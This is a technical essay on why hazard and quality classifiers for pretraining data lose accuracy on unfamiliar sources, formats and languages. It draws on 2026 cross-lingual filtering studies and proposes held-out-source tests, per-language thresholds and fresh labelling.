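A change of subject or source usually brings a change of style. Scientific papers name organisms in full, state quantities and follow a standard order. A forum post may abbreviate the names, misspell the key term and depend on an earlier post for context. Speech-recognition software can mistranscribe a technical term in a lecture as ordinary words. Code consists largely of variable names and symbols. A student trained on papers may miss hazards in the other formats, or flag harmless text for superficial reasons, as Minder's safety classifier did when it rated source code "severe".

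Sources also differ in how much of the target material they contain, even within one language. *propella-1* reports high educational value for 7.4% of documents extracted from German PDFs but only 0.6% of ordinary German web pages. A classifier for such documents with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 88% on the PDFs and 36% on the web pages. A developer who audited only the PDFs would greatly overestimate its precision on web pages, even if its recall and false-positive rate were the same on both.

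The most direct test is to hold out a whole source. For example, the developer trains the student without any forum posts, tests it on labelled forum posts, and repeats this for each source. Holding out topics works the same way. If the training set has no documents about a particular virus, recall on documents about that virus gives some idea of how the filter will handle a hazard that nobody thought to include. These tests need a reasonable number of hazardous documents in each group. With 100 hazardous forum posts and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

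*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) shows how much an ordinary test can overstate a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. A simple classifier based on character sequences had to identify which language model had produced a text after another process had rewritten it. It was right 99.3% to 99.8% of the time when its training set included examples of all four kinds of rewriting. When one kind was left out of training, accuracy on that kind averaged 95.7%, and was only 83.4% for transfer to a different writing style. For a hazard filter, the lowest figure matters most, because average accuracy can be high even when the filter misses most of the hazards from one source.

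O'Brien's team kept all versions of a paper in the same split, but the training and test data both contained lectures, exams and articles. The test was therefore closer to the 99% condition than to the 83% one. Leaving all lectures out of the training data would have shown whether the classifier could recognise hazardous knowledge in an unfamiliar format.

Developers can also test a student on pairs of documents. Some pairs give the same information in different styles, as in the Wikipedia study, and a student that has learned the hazard should give both documents the same label. Other pairs keep the style but remove the hazard, for example by changing a protocol for a dangerous virus into one for a harmless virus, and the student should label these two documents differently. The second kind of pair matters because a student that flags everything would pass the first test.

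A developer can also look for warning signs without any hazard labels, by training another classifier to tell the labelled sample from the rest of the corpus. Discriminative active learning, the selection rule that did best in Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech test, uses the same kind of classifier. If the classifier separates the two easily, much of the corpus is unlike anything the student learned from. The student may still be right about those documents, but the developer knows which ones to check.

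### Carrying a quality filter into other languages

Language is the most extreme of these shifts, since a page in Finnish shares almost no words with a page in English. Multilingual encoders, which are trained on text in many languages, give similar vectors to words with similar meanings, such as "science" and the German "Wissenschaft". A classifier fitted to the vectors of English pages may therefore work on German ones. Two studies from the same Swiss university tested this for quality filters in 2026.

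In April 2026, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues published *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. Their classifiers' positive examples came from curated collections, such as exam questions, chatbot conversations and answers based on Wikipedia, and the negative examples were random web pages. Each classifier was a small neural network whose input was vectors from XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder that covers about 100 languages. They then trained 1-billion-parameter language models on the pages that each classifier selected.

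One classifier trained on many languages beat classifiers trained on the target language alone in Chinese (42.4% average accuracy against 41.9%), Spanish (38.6% against 37.5%) and Arabic (37.6% against 37.1%). In French it scored slightly lower, at 40.6% against 40.9%.

The stronger test of transfer applied a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic to French pages. The model trained on the pages it selected scored 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for the model trained on the French classifier's selection and 39.5% for the one trained on unfiltered text. The Nordic classifier therefore did about as well as the French one. Its 0.6-point lead means little, because training a classifier on a different random sample moved the French results by 0.8 points.

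Turki and colleagues can't tell whether the classifier learned to recognise clear, informative writing or Wikipedia's formatting and the templates of instruction datasets, which look much the same in every language. The difference hardly matters for a quality filter if the selected text trains better models. But a hazard filter that had learned the formatting of scientific papers would also transfer well between languages, and it would miss hazardous forum posts in all of them.

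The team also found that page rankings from the Nordic classifier had a correlation of 0.88 with those from the French one, while rankings from a classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan had a correlation of only 0.71 with the French rankings. The team suggests that grammar specific to those languages interfered. However, that classifier also used a larger set of positive collections than the other two, which could explain the gap on its own.

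In October 2026, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues adapted two existing English student classifiers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, for use in other languages (*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*). They used Qwen3-32B to translate about five million web pages from 100 languages into English, then scored the translations with both classifiers. They trained a small network to predict each score from the vector of the original, untranslated page. The training data also included about a million English pages.

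Only training required translation, because the finished student classifies the original pages directly. The translation took about 750 GPU-hours. At that rate, translating just the 496 million German pages in FineWeb 2, a multilingual web corpus, would take about 74,000 GPU-hours.

| Model trained on the filtered text | No quality filter | Best earlier multilingual filter | Adapted FineWeb-Edu | Adapted DCLM |
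|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 38.5% | 41.2% | 41.4% | 40.9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 44.0% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 45.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 52.9% | 53.4% | 53.2% | 53.4% |

The adapted students matched the best earlier filter, which was trained on curated examples in each language. The gaps are narrower for the two larger models partly because the team used filtered text only in the last phase of their training. A student trained only on English pages also did well on most tests, but it did worse on questions about local cultures. On those questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.3% with the English-only student and 61.6% with the student trained on all the languages.

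Sabolčec and colleagues found that, in languages missing from the training set, the student could separate ordinary web pages from encyclopedia articles written by a language model. This held even in Basque, which is unrelated to any other living language. But the Wikipedia study suggests that the student may have been responding to style, since the original FineWeb-Edu student gives higher scores to encyclopedia style whatever the content. More convincing evidence comes from languages beyond the 100 most common, where the student's scores for web pages correlated positively with those of three language-model judges, apart from one language for each of two judges.

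### Thresholds in unfamiliar languages

Both teams selected a share of the highest-scoring pages within each language, usually the top 10%, and this method hides differences in scores between languages. The October student gave lower scores in languages it hadn't trained on. The Nordic classifier in the April study scored 90% of French pages below 0.027. It ranked French pages well, but a developer who applied a threshold of 0.5 would have kept very few of them.

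A hazard filter with one fixed threshold would flag fewer documents in such a language because scores would drop, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the language contained fewer hazards. *propella-1* argues for a separate threshold in each language, because the mix of content also varies between languages, even when the same software collected and cleaned the pages.

Removing a fixed share of each language, as a quality filter does, also causes errors when that share differs from the share that is harmful. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open multilingual models, used this rule for toxic text in nine languages. The developers trained a separate small network for each language on vectors from XLM-RoBERTa and removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores. If 1% of a language's documents were toxic, at least four fifths of those removed would be harmless.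 If 8% were toxic, the filter would leave in toxic documents amounting to at least 3% of the language's original total.

*Apertus* is the closest published example to a multilingual hazard filter, but it trained on toxic examples in every language, so it doesn't test transfer between languages. *propella-1* covers 57 languages and includes a rating for harmful content. It reports agreement with Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents and warns that the sample for each language may be too small to show differences. If the test set had the same share of English as the training set, about 35%, the other 56 languages would average about 35 documents each, probably too few to include a serious hazard.

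There appears to be no published test of whether a weapons filter trained in one language catches weapons text in another. Sabolčec and colleagues mention toxicity filtering only as future work. Evidence from related tasks is discouraging. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety methods developed in English often do worse in languages with little training data or complex word forms, and that they can suppress legitimate dialect and mixed-language writing. A quality filter can work across languages even when a hazard filter does not, because quality filtering requires only a roughly correct ranking, while hazard filtering depends on rare technical terms that a multilingual encoder may have seen only a few times.

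### Labelling afresh in each language

The alternative is to have a language model label pages in the target language and train a new classifier on those labels. Several teams have done this for educational quality. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic project in which Qwen2.5-72B scored 100,000 pages, and *Repetition over Diversity* used half a million German pages.

The German team trained 350-million-parameter models on text chosen by different filters. Models trained on text from the team's educational filter averaged 38.6%, compared with 37.3% for an earlier German filter trained on curated collections and 34.4% for random pages. Another earlier filter did worse than random pages, at 33.1%, which the team attributes to weaker judge and student models. New labels in the right language therefore don't guarantee a good filter.

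The Romanian project of Negoiță and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. The team trained a Romanian encoder on Gemma 3 12B's labels for more than a million Romanian pages, then compared its selections with those of JQL, a multilingual filter whose developers had tested judges in 35 languages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained further on about six billion tokens from the Romanian filter did better on all three benchmarks than the same model trained on a similar amount from JQL. The team had the budget for only one training run per filter, and the two filters used different judges, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of local labels.

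The same rubric can also work differently in two languages. Food and dining made up a similar share of Romanian and English web text before filtering, but the Romanian filter raised that share and the English one lowered it. The language of the prompt also affected accuracy. On the same 100 pages, Llama 3.3 70B's typical error was 1.00 points with an English prompt and 1.48 with a Romanian one, while Gemma 3 12B did slightly better with the Romanian prompt. A developer who translates a hazard rubric has to retest the judge in the new language.

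No study has compared transfer with fresh labelling under the same conditions. Fresh labelling looks like the better choice for hazards, because measuring recall in a language requires labelled hazards in that language anyway. Half a million judge labels would cost about $850 at the price per sample that Li's team paid, but experts who both understand the hazard and read the language are scarce.

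### Repairs and the evidence for them

The simplest fix is to give the hazardous and harmless training documents the same mix of lengths, formats and sources, so that those properties no longer help to predict the label. Nait Saada's result supports this for length. A training set like O'Brien's would need as many harmless papers as hazardous ones rewritten in each format, and additional harmless papers on closely related subjects.

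Rewritten training examples teach the student that a hazard can appear in several forms. The experiment on identifying language models suggests that such examples work very well for the forms they include and less well for others. It also shows the limits of a common safeguard, passing a classifier's uncertain cases to a stronger model. The classifier in the experiment could name several possible sources when it was unsure, but under an unfamiliar change of style it still named a single source 55% of the time, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. A student can misclassify a hazardous forum post with the same confidence, in which case the post would never reach the stronger model.

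Judge labels from the target corpus deal with the shift more directly, because the student trains on the kind of text it will classify. The Romanian and German results are encouraging. Turki's team also had encouraging results with hard negatives, replacing random web pages with fluent pages of little useful content that an earlier classifier had scored in the third quarter of its ranking. The change raised the French result from 40.9% to 41.7% and the multilingual classifier's Spanish result from 38.6% to 38.9%, though the French gain is no larger than the variation between random samples. All of this evidence concerns quality. O'Brien's team added judge-labelled web pages to its biology papers but published no comparison with a classifier trained without them.

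Sampling from the target corpus works best if it covers every large source and includes low-scoring documents. Labeling 10,000 documents from each of 20 sources would cost about $340. Negoiță and colleagues report that a narrow range of formats in their training data reduced their classifier's accuracy, even with a million labels.

Periodic relabelling has the least evidence behind it. The argument for it is that a filter built in 2019 would have had no examples of writing about COVID, which later caused many of the false alarms in O'Brien's filter. Markov's team did label new user traffic in each round of its moderation loop, but its experiment compared ways of choosing samples, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the labelling had stopped. A developer could test this by freezing one student, updating another with labels from each new web crawl, and comparing both on expert-labelled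 documents from the latest crawl. The developer would also need to check the judge and its rubric each time, since a judge with no training data on a new hazard may label it harmless in every round.
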